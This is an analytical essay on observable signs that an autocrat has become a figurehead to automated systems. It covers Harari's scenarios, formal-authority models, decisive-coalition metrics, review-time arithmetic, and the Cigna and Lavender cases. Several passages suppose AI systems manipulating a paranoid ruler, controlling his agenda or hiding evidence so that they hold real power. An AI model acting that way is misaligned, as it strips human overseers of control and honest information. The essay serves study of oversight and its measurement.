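# Observable signs that an autocrat has become a figurehead to automated systems

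## Nominal rulers, opaque regimes and machines in government

A figurehead is a ruler who keeps the formal right to decide but whose wishes no longer determine the decisions. The last Merovingian kings of the Franks reigned while their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, ran the kingdom, until one of those officials, Pippin, deposed Childeric III in 751 and took the crown. In Japan, the emperor in Kyoto formally appointed each Tokugawa shogun, but from 1603 to 1867 the shoguns governed with little reference to the emperor's views. In both places the monarch had formal authority, the recognised right to decide, while someone else had real authority, effective control over what the government does. Economists have formal models of how the two become separated.

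Some figureheads are openly acknowledged. Britain's monarch has to assent to every act of Parliament and has not refused since 1708, and people understand that the assent is a formality. Outsiders have much less evidence to judge by in an autocracy. A ruler risks a challenge if his officials suspect that he has lost control, so he has a strong reason to keep up the appearance of command. The people who control him usually want the same thing, since issuing orders in his name makes them lawful and leaves him to take the blame when they go wrong. There is also no free press, independent court or opposition party with the power to make the records public.

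During the Cold War, Western diplomats, journalists and intelligence analysts practised Kremlinology, which means inferring who holds power in a closed regime from indirect public evidence. They noted who stood near the leader on Lenin's Mausoleum, the order in which *Pravda* listed the leadership, whose portrait had been taken down and which stock phrase had disappeared from speeches. Rank mattered enormously to Soviet officials, so the regime took care over protocol, and a change in protocol probably meant something. Analysts often couldn't tell what it meant. A missing minister might be in disgrace or just ill. This problem, that two different distributions of power can produce the same visible behaviour, is called observational equivalence. Analysts could at least assume that whoever held power was a person, with a rank and a place in the line-up.

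### How government work passes to software

Governments have used automated systems for decades. In its broad sense, the term covers any software that recommends, makes or carries out government decisions, including a program that calculates pensions from a fixed formula. AI agents, a newer kind, are programs that use an AI model to work out the steps toward a goal and then carry them out through other software. A chatbot can draft a letter for an official to send, while an agent can also look up the case, send the letter, log it and follow up if no answer comes.

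Automated systems tend to take over such work gradually. In a ministry that appoints district officials, for example, the system at first only compiles a file on each candidate, and the minister reads the files and chooses. Then it recommends one candidate, and the minister approves that choice or picks someone else. Next, its choice takes effect at midnight unless someone objects, so the minister's silence, which used to mean that no one was appointed, now counts as consent. Finally, the system makes appointments on its own, and the ministry finds out who got the job only if someone asks afterwards.

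The minister can lose power before the end of this sequence. A system that only informs the minister already has some agenda control, meaning power over which options and facts reach the person who decides. A candidate whose file never arrives will not get the post. Approval can also become empty long before anyone abolishes it. If the minister has an hour a day for four hundred recommendations, each gets nine seconds, which is too little time to choose an official. The result is a decision handoff, in which AI makes the decisions in practice even if a human still approves them. However, a ruler who sets the rules for parking fines, can inspect the results and can switch the system off may let it act alone without losing anything that matters to him.

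Careful human review of a machine's choices and routine approval of them can look identical from outside. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari described this problem in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, after trying to find out how Israel's army was using AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. One camp held that soldiers bombed the targets the system chose, with very little oversight, while the other insisted that analysts checked every target thoroughly. Both agreed that the AI found the targets and that humans did the shooting. Harari did not know whom to believe, and thought it likely that practice had varied between phases of the war.

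### Harari's case that dictators are the easier target

Harari is also the best-known proponent of the idea that autocrats in particular could become puppets of their machines. His book *Nexus* (2024) treats political systems as networks for moving information. In a dictatorship, information flows to a single hub and orders flow out of it, whereas in a democracy many decisions never pass through the centre, and courts, newspapers and elections can correct the centre when it errs. He argues that centralised systems did badly in the twentieth century because the people at the hub could not process all the information they received. AI might solve that problem, which gives dictators a strong motive to adopt it.

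The same centralisation makes them vulnerable. Harari points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, whereas powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An AI system in government would be another subordinate, possibly more capable than any before it. In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian news site Spotmedia, he says that an AI that learned to manipulate the president of the United States might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaigning organisations. In an authoritarian network it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

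Harari's model for that individual is Tiberius, emperor of Rome from AD 14 to 37. In a passage of *Nexus* that katxwoods posted to Reddit as *The easiest way for an AI to seize power is not by…*, Harari argues that an AI could seize power more easily by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius" than by escaping from Dr Frankenstein's laboratory. Tiberius left Rome in AD 26 and soon settled on the island of Capri. Much of what he then heard about the Senate and his own family came through Sejanus, the commander of his guard, who used the position to ruin his rivals. Tiberius kept the right to decide, but he relied on the facts that Sejanus let through. A system that compiled a modern ruler's daily briefing would be in much the same position as Sejanus.

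In Harari's second scenario, nobody needs to deceive the ruler. He described it in June 2020 in a conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister (transcript published by Barmé (2020) in *Viral Alarm*). Harari imagined China's Communist Party letting an algorithm appoint its lower-ranking officials, while the Politburo, the party's top leadership, keeps the appointments that are most political. The algorithm tracks some 80 million members, learns from experience and promotes people for reasons that soon nobody in the party understands. If the Politburo later wants its power back, it finds that the algorithm has already chosen everyone below it. Harari offered this as the plot of a science-fiction story he might write if he had time, so it deserves little weight as a forecast. But it shows, as the Tiberius story does not, that a well-informed ruler can still lose real authority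 if he no longer picks the people who carry out his orders.

One objection is that autocrats are suspicious. A ruler who does not trust his generals has no clear reason to trust a program, especially one supplied by a foreign company or an ambitious ministry. Autocrats often run several security services that spy on one another, and they could treat their software the same way. Tang suggested something similar in the conversation Barmé published, though for private individuals rather than dictators. A person could keep several assistants and let them compare notes, so that the others can warn them when one stops serving their interests. In the case of Sejanus, a single channel he did not control was apparently enough to expose him. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius learned of the plot from his sister-in-law Antonia, who sent a letter to Capri with a trusted slave. In AD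 31 Tiberius denounced Sejanus in a letter to the Senate, and Sejanus died the same day.

Harari concedes part of this. In the record of the conversation kept by PDIS, a Taiwanese government office, he says that the only missing ingredient is enough trust in the algorithm among "the people higher up". But he thinks suspicion can be used against the person who has it. The chapter summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, retells a thought experiment from the book in which a security algorithm wakes a dictator to warn him that his defence minister is about to stage a coup. If he ignores the warning he may die, but if he acts on it, he lets the algorithm decide who lives and who stays in office, and removes a man who might have contradicted it next time. He could set up a body of human experts to supervise the algorithm, but SuperSummary's study guide, *Nexus*, notes that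 such a body could limit his own power. Harari therefore thinks dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

Which side is right probably depends on whether the ruler's sources of information stay independent of each other. Two AI systems that read the same police reports, or run on the same underlying model, would often agree whether or not they were right, and the ruler might mistake their agreement for confirmation. A few old friends he can telephone could be more useful to him. Harari's claim that manipulating a paranoid leader would be "like stealing candy from a baby" goes well beyond his evidence, which consists of human courtiers, some of whom, like Sejanus, were eventually executed. A narrower and more convincing claim is that capturing one office gains much more in a country where that office controls the rest.

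### States that need fewer people

Both of Harari's scenarios involve an algorithm that gains somebody's trust. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that requires no scheming by humans or machines. It argues that states have served human interests partly because they could not run without humans. Governments needed workers to tax, soldiers to fight and clerks to administer, which gave ordinary people some leverage even where they had no vote. Even totalitarian states needed people, at least to staff the security apparatus. The paper uses rentier states, which live on oil revenue and similar income more than on taxes, to suggest what happens when this need weakens. Such states can be less attentive to their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

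AI could reduce a government's need for people in three areas. If AI systems come to do much of a country's work, more of its taxes will come from their output, and the government will have less reason to educate its people or keep them productive. In the security forces, people can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside while others overthrow the government, and a largely automated force would remove most of that discretion. In the law, officials and judges now use some judgment when they apply general rules to particular people. If AI drafts and interprets the rules, the rules may become too complicated for people to deal with the legal system without AI.

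Governments would still have reasons to automate their work. Kulveit and colleagues list competition with other states, the lower cost and greater speed of automated administration, and the promise of tighter control. If the state does manage to control an AI system, that system builds no power base of its own, takes no bribes and does not defy orders on principle, so an autocrat would presumably see it as the ideal subordinate. Politicians might ostensibly still make the decisions while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Both citizens and politicians could then lose influence over high-level decisions.

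This last step has the weakest support. The paper mostly discusses citizens losing their hold on states, and the rentier states support that part reasonably well. They do not show rulers losing their hold, since oil money has made the Gulf monarchs less dependent on their subjects but has hardly turned them into figureheads. For a ruler to lose control as well, something else has to happen, most likely the loss of the officials who kept him informed and carried out his orders. A general who can refuse an order can also tell the ruler that the system's casualty figures look wrong. Once the general and his staff have gone, the ruler depends on the system and on its operators, the people who build, configure, supply or maintain it.

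An outsider would find this kind of change hard to date because, unlike a coup, it happens gradually. A ministry adopts a drafting tool, a department leaves some posts unfilled, and an approval becomes a formality. Each step may look like ordinary modernisation to everyone involved, including the ruler.

### What an observer might look for

No autocrat is known to have become a figurehead to automated systems. Governments use AI, and the United Arab Emirates has a programme to move government work onto AI agents, but a ruler can use a system heavily without obeying it. Evidence about what such a case would look like has to come from comparable ones, such as rulers whose ministers became too powerful, or public offices that handed narrower decisions to software. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people keep over their institutions, but admit that many of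 these systems have no external reference point to measure against.

Four signs seem worth looking for, though a government under firm human control could show any of them. Decisions may come out faster than people can review them, as would happen if approval had become a formality. Policy may stay consistent across ministries and over time although nobody can identify the official, adviser or faction behind it. Leaders may reverse course and be unable to explain why. In the conversation that Barmé published, Harari gave the example of a prime minister who acts on an algorithm's forecast of a financial crisis and follows its recommended response, although it cannot provide reasons that a human could understand. The staff around key systems may also shrink until too few people remain to check the output or do the work by hand.

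## How to define and measure a ruler's real authority

Every ruler leaves most decisions to someone else. Aghion and Tirole (1997) remark in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. A ruler's real authority depends on whether his wishes still determine the outcome on the matters he cares about. An observer could test this in principle, but only with cases in which the ruler wanted one thing and the automated system would have chosen another. Those cases may be rare, and both sides have reasons to hide them.

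### How a ruler can keep the veto and lose control

Aghion and Tirole modeled a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates the options and recommends one. They had companies in mind, but a ruler and a subordinate (human or software) fit the roles reasonably well. At first all the options look identical. One is best for the ruler, who would gain B from it, and one is best for the subordinate, who would gain b. At least one is so bad that a ruler who knows nothing about the options would rather do nothing than pick at random.

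Both then try to find out what the options are worth. The ruler succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise his odds by trying harder. If the ruler finds out, he takes the option he likes best and ignores the recommendation. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends the option that suits him best, and the ruler approves it because guessing could turn out far worse. If neither finds out, nothing happens.

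How much the ruler loses by approving blindly depends on how closely their interests agree. The model expresses this as a number α, above 0 and at most 1. When the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, the ruler gets αB on average. In the simplest version α is just the chance that both have the same favourite. A second number, β, does the same job for the subordinate when the ruler's favourite goes ahead. The two payoffs are then:

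Ruler's payoff = EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of the ruler's effort

Subordinate's payoff = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − cost of the subordinate's effort

The first term in each line covers the cases where the ruler knows enough to choose. The second covers the cases where only the subordinate does. The factor (1 − E)e, which appears in both lines, is therefore the probability that the subordinate has real authority, even though the ruler could veto anything.

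As an invented example, suppose α is 0.8 and e is 0.9. If E is 0.5, the ruler finds out the facts half the time and makes 50% of the choices himself, while the subordinate makes 45%. Ignoring the effort he spends learning the facts, the ruler gets 86% of the benefit he could have had. If E falls to 0.05, the ruler makes 5% of the choices and the subordinate makes 85.5%, but the ruler still gets about 73% of the possible benefit. He has lost nine-tenths of his control but only about a seventh of his benefit, and he spends much less effort learning the facts, so he might not notice that anything is wrong. In the full model, his loss of benefit would be even smaller, because a subordinate works harder when the ruler interferes less.

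Overload can lower E. Aghion and Tirole give the ruler several subordinates and assume that attention becomes harder to give as the total he spends on them rises, so each new subordinate makes it harder to check the others. Checking any one of them gains him (1 − αe)B, which is the benefit of knowing minus what he would have got anyway by approving. That gain shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed. If the same holds for software, a more capable system gives the ruler less reason to examine its work, and he may stop checking just as it takes over more important decisions.

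Urgency works differently. In another version of the model, the ruler can start checking only when a proposal arrives, and he loses a day of the project's benefits for each day he spends checking. If the project will soon be obsolete, he gives it a cursory look. If he also trusts the subordinate enough, he approves it without looking. A ruler with ten minutes to respond to a run on the currency would be in a similar position.

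Neither overload nor haste proves that a ruler has lost power against his will. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run organisations always overload the boss somewhat, because a busy boss can credibly promise not to interfere, which encourages subordinates to show initiative. The point about initiative applies poorly to software, because overruling software does not reduce its effort. For an automated system, b, the subordinate's private benefit in their model, would have to represent whatever objective the system's operators or training gave it.

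Lacking real authority in this model also differs from being a figurehead. Suppose α equals 1 and the ruler approves everything blindly. The subordinate makes every choice, but the ruler gets exactly what he would have picked himself. Whether he is a figurehead depends less on who made the choices than on what happens when the two would choose differently.

### The child king and the vizier

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers a test that needs no payoffs. It distinguishes handing off decisions to AI systems from handing off trust, which means relying on AI systems not to ruin you when they could. A government could hand off trust without handing off decisions, for example by letting AI systems run its computer security while politicians kept arguing and giving orders that the systems obeyed.

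The test for a decision handoff is whose thinking best predicts what the state will do. Imagine a child king who trusts his grand vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, and nobody would overrule him if he objected. But an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's thinking and mostly ignore the king's.

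An observer could test a ruler's authority by having two forecasters predict the government's decisions before they are announced. One forecaster gets everything known about the ruler, such as his speeches, old quarrels and past decisions. The other gets everything known about the automated system, including its official objective and, if the government uses a commercial model, access to that model to ask it the same questions. Only the decisions on which they disagree count. If the second forecaster is consistently right about those, the ruler's wishes probably matter less than they seem to. This test would be fairly easy to run on a government that used a public model, but nearly impossible on one that had built its own in secret.

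Even a clear win would leave room for doubt, because a vizier who has served the king for years may propose only what he knows the king will like. Someone who studies that vizier will predict the kingdom's policy very well, because his proposals already reflect the king's preferences.

One reader of the essay called both kinds of handoff "slippery" and, loosely speaking, unfalsifiable. A company's employees could destroy it tomorrow if they all decided to, yet it seems odd to say that the shareholders have handed over their trust. Control comes in degrees, so two people who disagree about whether a handoff has happened may only be drawing the line in different places. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how well people have designed the checks, and whether power sits with one AI or with several that compete. A respondent disagreed that the concepts were unfalsifiable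 but agreed that they should be easier to measure. The objection applies more to handoffs of trust than to handoffs of decisions, since anyone can score a forecast. But the score only measures the degree of control, and someone still has to decide how low it must fall before the ruler counts as a figurehead.

The other difficulty is that a president might make every decision himself but rely on analyses written by an AI system. The commenter suggested calling this "epistemic handoff" and described it as a decision handoff in disguise. It is a form of agenda control, which Sejanus practised on Tiberius. The vizier test can detect some of it, provided the forecaster predicts decisions from the system's objective and not just from the contents of the briefing. Any competent ruler who reads that a river has flooded will send help, so his doing so is not evidence that the report's author controls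 him.

### Counting who can settle a decision

The most formal proposal so far is *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that gets its way on a choice whenever all its members agree, whatever anyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power if any one member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many of the members are people and how many are AI systems.

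A council of five ministers that decides by majority vote illustrates these measures. Any three ministers can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If automated systems take over two seats, only one of the ten is still entirely human, though every coalition still needs at least one human member. If they take a third seat, the systems can outvote the two human ministers. The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so an observer who tracked only their size would miss the change.

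The example combines two of the three routes by which Moon and Boudreaux think AI could erode human control. Humans lose their place in the decision (disenfranchisement), and AI systems gain one (enfranchisement). Boudreaux considers the third route, agenda control, the most subtle. In an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he points out that the options an AI leaves out are "just not there anymore", so nobody knows to ask for them. If a system decided which two options the ministers saw, humans could still hold all five seats on the council, and a count of seats would show no change.

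Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A parliament's distance from that state would be a useful warning sign, but an absolute autocracy is already there, since the ruler alone can decide everything. If a machine took his place, there would still be one coalition with one member, though a different one, and the constitution, seals and signatures would still name the ruler. The measures are more useful in the many autocracies where the ruler needs his generals or his party to go along with him. There an observer could ask whether a decision that used to need the army's consent still needs it.

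Boudreaux also suggests tracking simpler trends: how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions the AI handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" along these lines for governments, companies and researchers. A closed regime is very unlikely to let foreigners conduct one. The override rate is the same measure as the refusal rate, and it can mislead even people with full access to the files.

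### Why a loyal servant and a hidden master leave the same record

Aghion and Tirole suggest several ways to measure real authority. Researchers could use questionnaires, find out whom people in the organisation court, or check whether decisions tend to suit those who recommended them. They could also count how often the boss overrules a subordinate, but Aghion and Tirole warn that this count needs a correction for self-censorship, because subordinates don't send up proposals they know the boss will reject.

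The political scientist Carl Friedrich described what he called the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust what they do to the response they expect from someone powerful, so that person can get his way without giving an order. A long run of approvals in a ruler's archive can therefore mean either that his servant guesses his wishes correctly or that the servant has become his master, since the ruler would overrule neither.

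American political scientists ran into this problem when they studied Congress. Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, compared two theories about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. One was that such agencies act independently of Congress, the other that Congress controls them. Supporters of the first theory had pointed to how rarely Congress held hearings, how casually it approved budgets and appointments, and how little its members knew about the agencies' work. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran reply that effective control would produce the same evidence. The better a threat of punishment works, the less visible it is, because an agency that expects to lose its budget if it misbehaves will behave, and Congress then has no reason to investigate.

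Telling the theories apart required a measure of what Congress wanted. The study used the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gave to senators, which predicted 82% of senators' votes on issues concerning the commission. The commission's work seemed to follow the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher, a larger share of the commission's cases fell under the new Truth-in-Lending Act and a smaller share under older laws, such as those on fur and wool labels.

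After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had sat on it before, and its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979. The commission had many cases under way and didn't change course in time. Congress held angry hearings in 1979, stopped the commission's attempt to regulate advertising to children, and restricted its powers. Weingast and Moran interpreted this as a conflict between the new members and an agency that had done what their predecessors wanted, though many people at the time thought Congress was reining in a runaway agency.

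Weingast and Moran's evidence is weaker than their conclusion. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, an anonymous set of graduate students' notes on their 1983 paper, mentions serious problems with the statistics, which led the two to redo the work with Randall Calvert in 1986. The subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission may also have agreed because the same circle of consumer activists was at work in both, rather than because the senators controlled the commission. Michael Pertschuk, who became the commission's chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the legislation that the commission enforced.

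*Executive Power in American Institutional Development* (Whittington and Carpenter, 2003) quotes with approval a related complaint by the political scientist Terry Moe. He wrote that control of this kind "may make legislators happy", but it doesn't necessarily explain why agencies behave as they do. Whittington and Carpenter add that a legislature may go along with an executive that has its own power base, which they call acquiescence, rather than delegate or abandon its power, so it can keep some power and still fail to get its way.

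Acquiescence is easiest to prove when the loser has already stated his wishes publicly. Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) describes how Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture, took over the national forest reserves in 1905. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had denounced the plan on the House floor two years earlier. Pinchot won over the press, ranchers' organisations, women's clubs and some of the congressmen who had applauded Cannon's speech. He then charged loggers and ranchers fees that the transfer act had never contemplated. Cannon's speech rules out the possibility that Pinchot was only carrying out Cannon's wishes. An autocrat who expects to lose has good reason to keep his opposition private, and he can claim afterwards that he wanted the result all along.

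An observer who has no such record can still use Weingast and Moran's method, which is to wait for preferences to change and see whether policy follows. If a new ruler with known, different views takes power while the system stays the same, and policy doesn't change, that is some evidence that the ruler lacks real authority. It may be more informative when the operators replace the model and the ruler stays the same. If policy then shifts within weeks, with no new crisis, the software was probably doing more than carrying out orders. Even then, the ruler may have ordered the replacement because he wanted the new policy.

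### A thousand decisions

How often a government's decisions match the ruler's wishes is a poor measure of his authority if he and the automated system usually agree. Suppose a government makes 1,000 decisions in a year, and on 950 of them the ruler's preferred option is also the one the system would select. If the ruler gets his way on 45 of the other 50, he is plainly in charge, and outcomes match his wishes 99.5% of the time. If he gets his way on only 5, outcomes still match his wishes 95.5% of the time, even though he loses nine conflicts out of ten.

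An outsider would have trouble distinguishing a ruler who gets what he wants in 99% of decisions from one who does in 95%, because the outsider has to guess what each ruler wanted. If each decision has two options and the observer misjudges the second ruler's wishes 5% of the time, that ruler will appear to get what he wants in about 91% of decisions. The first ruler will appear to have the same success rate if the observer misjudges his wishes a little under 9% of the time. Nobody who studies a closed regime knows their own error rate precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

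An observer who came across one of the 50 conflicts at random, and could be sure what the ruler had wanted, would be nine times as likely to see the ruler lose in the second government as in the first. A few well-documented conflicts could therefore be better evidence of a ruler's authority than years of official gazettes, though an observer would still need to weigh them against everything else known about the regime.

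Even rejections can disappear from the record if the system learns to anticipate them. Initially, the first ruler rejects 45 proposals a year and the second rejects 5. If the system learns which proposals each ruler would successfully refuse and stops making them, both files will contain 1,000 approvals. The first ruler still gets his way in 995 cases and the second in 955, but the difference is now in proposals that never reached them. An observer would need the system's discarded drafts to find it, or a witness who heard the ruler complain about something he then signed.

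In a democracy, researchers can ask the people involved. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) surveyed US federal executives about how much influence Congress and the president had over their agencies. Officials in an autocracy would take a serious risk by answering such a survey frankly, so researchers must rely on defectors, leaked papers and memoirs. These sources don't provide a random sample of conflicts. Defectors often have a grievance, and a regime that wants to show a ruler in command will publicise the times he rejected a recommendation.

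The subject of the conflicts also matters. A ruler who wins 45 arguments over monuments and street names but loses 5 over the army, the budget and his own succession has very little power, even though he wins 90% of the time. Aghion and Tirole describe the opposite arrangement as sensible for a boss who wants subordinates to keep showing initiative. He lets them have their way on minor matters and intervenes when the stakes are high. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because the boss knows what he would have preferred and chooses not to insist on it. A low refusal rate therefore means little unless someone has sorted the decisions by importance.

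### Rulers who defer and rulers who change their minds

*Types of Handoff to AIs* takes a scenario from *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast, in which a committee of people formally commands an army of superintelligent AI systems. The systems negotiate a treaty with China, and the committee doesn't object. It has stopped objecting because whenever it did, the systems patiently explained why it was wrong, and it eventually agreed, having only wasted time. This is a decision handoff by the vizier test, but it is less clear that the committee members are figureheads, since the systems would obey them if they insisted.

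The best way to tell a ruler who delegates from a figurehead is to ask what would happen if he changed his mind. A king who tells his vizier to do as he thinks best, but could take back the tax system next week, has chosen to hand over real decisions. He isn't a figurehead, because his wishes still determine what happens. In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss can stop a project after it has begun but loses something by doing so, and therefore steps in only when the stakes justify it. Similarly, a ruler who could recover control only by shutting down the pension system and the air defences will almost never use his right to do so.

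Taking decisions back from AI can become harder while nobody is paying attention. Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to do it: they may have lost the skills, the systems may be too deeply embedded to remove easily, and the AIs would have to give up power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, distinguishes how much influence people have at a given moment from the chance that they lose it for good. It doesn't treat dependence or temporary delegation as permanent loss, and it doesn't require people to supervise every action, so long as they can still challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. A ruler who defers freely can pass from temporary delegation to permanent loss without knowing it until he tries to refuse something.

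Whether an autocrat was wise to defer to automated systems doesn't change who decides. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what people want it to. That may be true, and the subjects of a cruel autocrat might be better off if he had lost control.

A ruler whose wishes come from an automated system is harder to classify. Harari describes a dictator whose security algorithm warns him of a coup. The dictator sincerely wants his defence minister gone and gets what he wants, so he doesn't meet the literal definition of a figurehead. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, by Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, divides an agency's autonomy into forming goals independently and being able to act on them. The same division works for rulers, and this dictator can still act on his goals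 but may no longer form them independently.

A ruler isn't a figurehead just because someone influenced him, or every ruler with advisers would be one. Some of the congressmen who applauded Cannon voted for Pinchot's plan two years later, perhaps because Pinchot had the better argument. A reasonable test is whether the ruler would return to his old view if he saw what the system had left out. Suppose a dictator acts against a minister because an algorithm reported that the minister was plotting. If the report was true, the algorithm informed the dictator's decision. If the algorithm suppressed evidence that would have cleared the minister, it made the decision and the dictator carried it out, so he counts as a figurehead.

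Counting decisions fails completely when the system persuades the ruler. If it changes his mind on all 50 points of disagreement, outcomes match his wishes 1,000 times out of 1,000, five more than for the ruler who was firmly in charge. An observer can do a little better by comparing policy with what the ruler wanted before the system arrived, or with what he tells people who get their information elsewhere. Neither comparison is strong evidence on its own, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

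## Decisions issued faster than people can review them

An outsider who cannot read a ruler's files may still be able to count his decisions, and the count limits how carefully anyone could have examined them. The relevant quantity is review capacity, the human time available to examine decisions, compared with the number of decisions:

Maximum review time per decision = (reviewers × hours each one works) ÷ decisions issued

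A ruler who signs 2,000 decisions in a 12-hour day has at most 21.6 seconds to review each one. If fifty officials spend eight hours on the same 2,000 decisions, they have 12 minutes for each. An observer who counts only the ruler's time would underestimate the available time by a factor of about 33.

Twelve minutes may be enough to review a visa application, but not a criminal appeal. If a proper check takes an hour, the fifty officials can properly check only 400 of the 2,000 decisions, and they can only glance at the rest or skip them. If two officials have to read every file, each has six minutes per file.

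The result is the most time officials could spend on each decision, so a low figure is more informative than a high one. Nine seconds per decision rules out careful review, while 12 minutes only makes it possible, since the officials may not use the time. Diligent review by fifty officials would keep the decisions under human control, but not necessarily under the ruler's.

### Counting decisions from outside

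Closed regimes rarely publish all their decisions, but numbering can reveal how many there are. Russia numbers its presidential decrees in sequence and withholds some of them, so journalists have estimated the number of secret decrees from the gaps. An observer who has seen only a few scattered decrees can use the method that Allied statisticians applied to the serial numbers of German tanks in the Second World War. If the observer has k decrees and the highest number among them is m, the best estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. For forty decrees with a highest number of 1,950, the estimate is about 1,998. This method assumes that the forty are a random sample, which is doubtful if the regime publishes mainly routine decrees.

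It is also hard to say what counts as one decision. In January 2025 Donald Trump issued a single proclamation that pardoned most of the roughly 1,500 people charged over the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Counting each pardon separately would suggest that he gave each a few seconds, but it seems closer to the truth that he made one decision about a group. A better test is whether the outcomes differ from person to person in ways that a simple rule can't reproduce. For example, if 1,500 prisoners get 1,500 different sentences on one afternoon, somebody or something examined each case.

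### Reaction time and the ruler's sleep

Reaction time can be measured without a full count of decisions. It is the interval between an event that nobody could have scheduled and the government's response. For the ruler to decide on the response, someone has to notice the event, tell him, explain the options and then carry out his choice. If a bank fails at 3:10 in the morning and the government has frozen the accounts of forty named companies by 3:14, the ruler probably didn't pick the companies. But he may have approved a plan for bank failures last year or given a duty officer the power to act. A fast response is stronger evidence that he didn't make the decision when it fits details of the event that nobody could have planned for.

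Militaries have already shortened some of these intervals greatly. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, reports in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to some American cockpits from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. This sped up the delivery of a warning, which a pilot can still ignore. A fast reaction suggests lost control only if the choice itself is made that quickly.

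The other measure is how much a government does while its ruler is asleep, on a plane or under anaesthetic. If a ruler sleeps seven hours a night and orders go out at an even rate around the clock, about 29% of them will go out while the ruler is asleep. A ruler who personally decides things should leave a gap in those hours. On the morning of D-Day in 1944, German commanders asked to move armoured reserves toward Normandy and had to wait until the afternoon, partly because Hitler was asleep and nobody wanted to act without him. The delay is strong evidence that he was in charge. Under Stalin, who worked late into the night, ministers in Moscow stayed at their desks in case he telephoned.

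The timing of actions is more useful than the timing of announcements, because an official gazette may come out at nine every morning regardless of when decisions were made. Troop movements, border closures and central bank trades have their own timestamps. Orders that continue through the night are weak evidence, since most modern governments have night shifts. A change in the pattern is more informative, such as when a government stops pausing for its ruler's holidays.

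### What people do with a few seconds

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that people can review decisions far less than the maximum possible. The health insurer Cigna used a program called PXDX to flag claims where the test didn't match an approved diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

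One of the doctors, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she reviewed claims for eight hours on each of about forty working days, the formula gives nine and a half seconds per claim. An outsider who knew only her total could therefore have ruled out a proper medical review, but would have overestimated the time Cigna's doctors typically spent by a factor of eight.

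Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also disputed that doctors denied claims without examining them. Patients sued in 2023, and a Harvard law professor told The Hospitalist it was the first lawsuit he knew of over AI in the denial of health claims, though PXDX was closer to a lookup table than to modern AI. Since January 2025, California has required insurers to have a doctor or other qualified professional, not software, make decisions about medical necessity.

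Lavender, the Israeli army's system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, had at its peak marked 37,000 people as potential targets, according to Utrecht University's summary of a 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. An intelligence officer described spending 20 seconds on each. At that speed, checking all 37,000 would take about 206 hours, or a working week for five analysts. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* adds that officers signed off this quickly even though they knew the system misidentified people.

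The Conversation quotes the army as saying that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of every target, which is its side of the dispute that Harari couldn't settle. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds this at least partly compatible with the officers' account, because the army was stating the rules and the officers were describing what they did. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous sources and mostly concerns the early part of the war.

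### How often officials say no

Refusal rates (the share of a system's proposals that the human in charge rejects or changes) are available for several public systems, and most are low.

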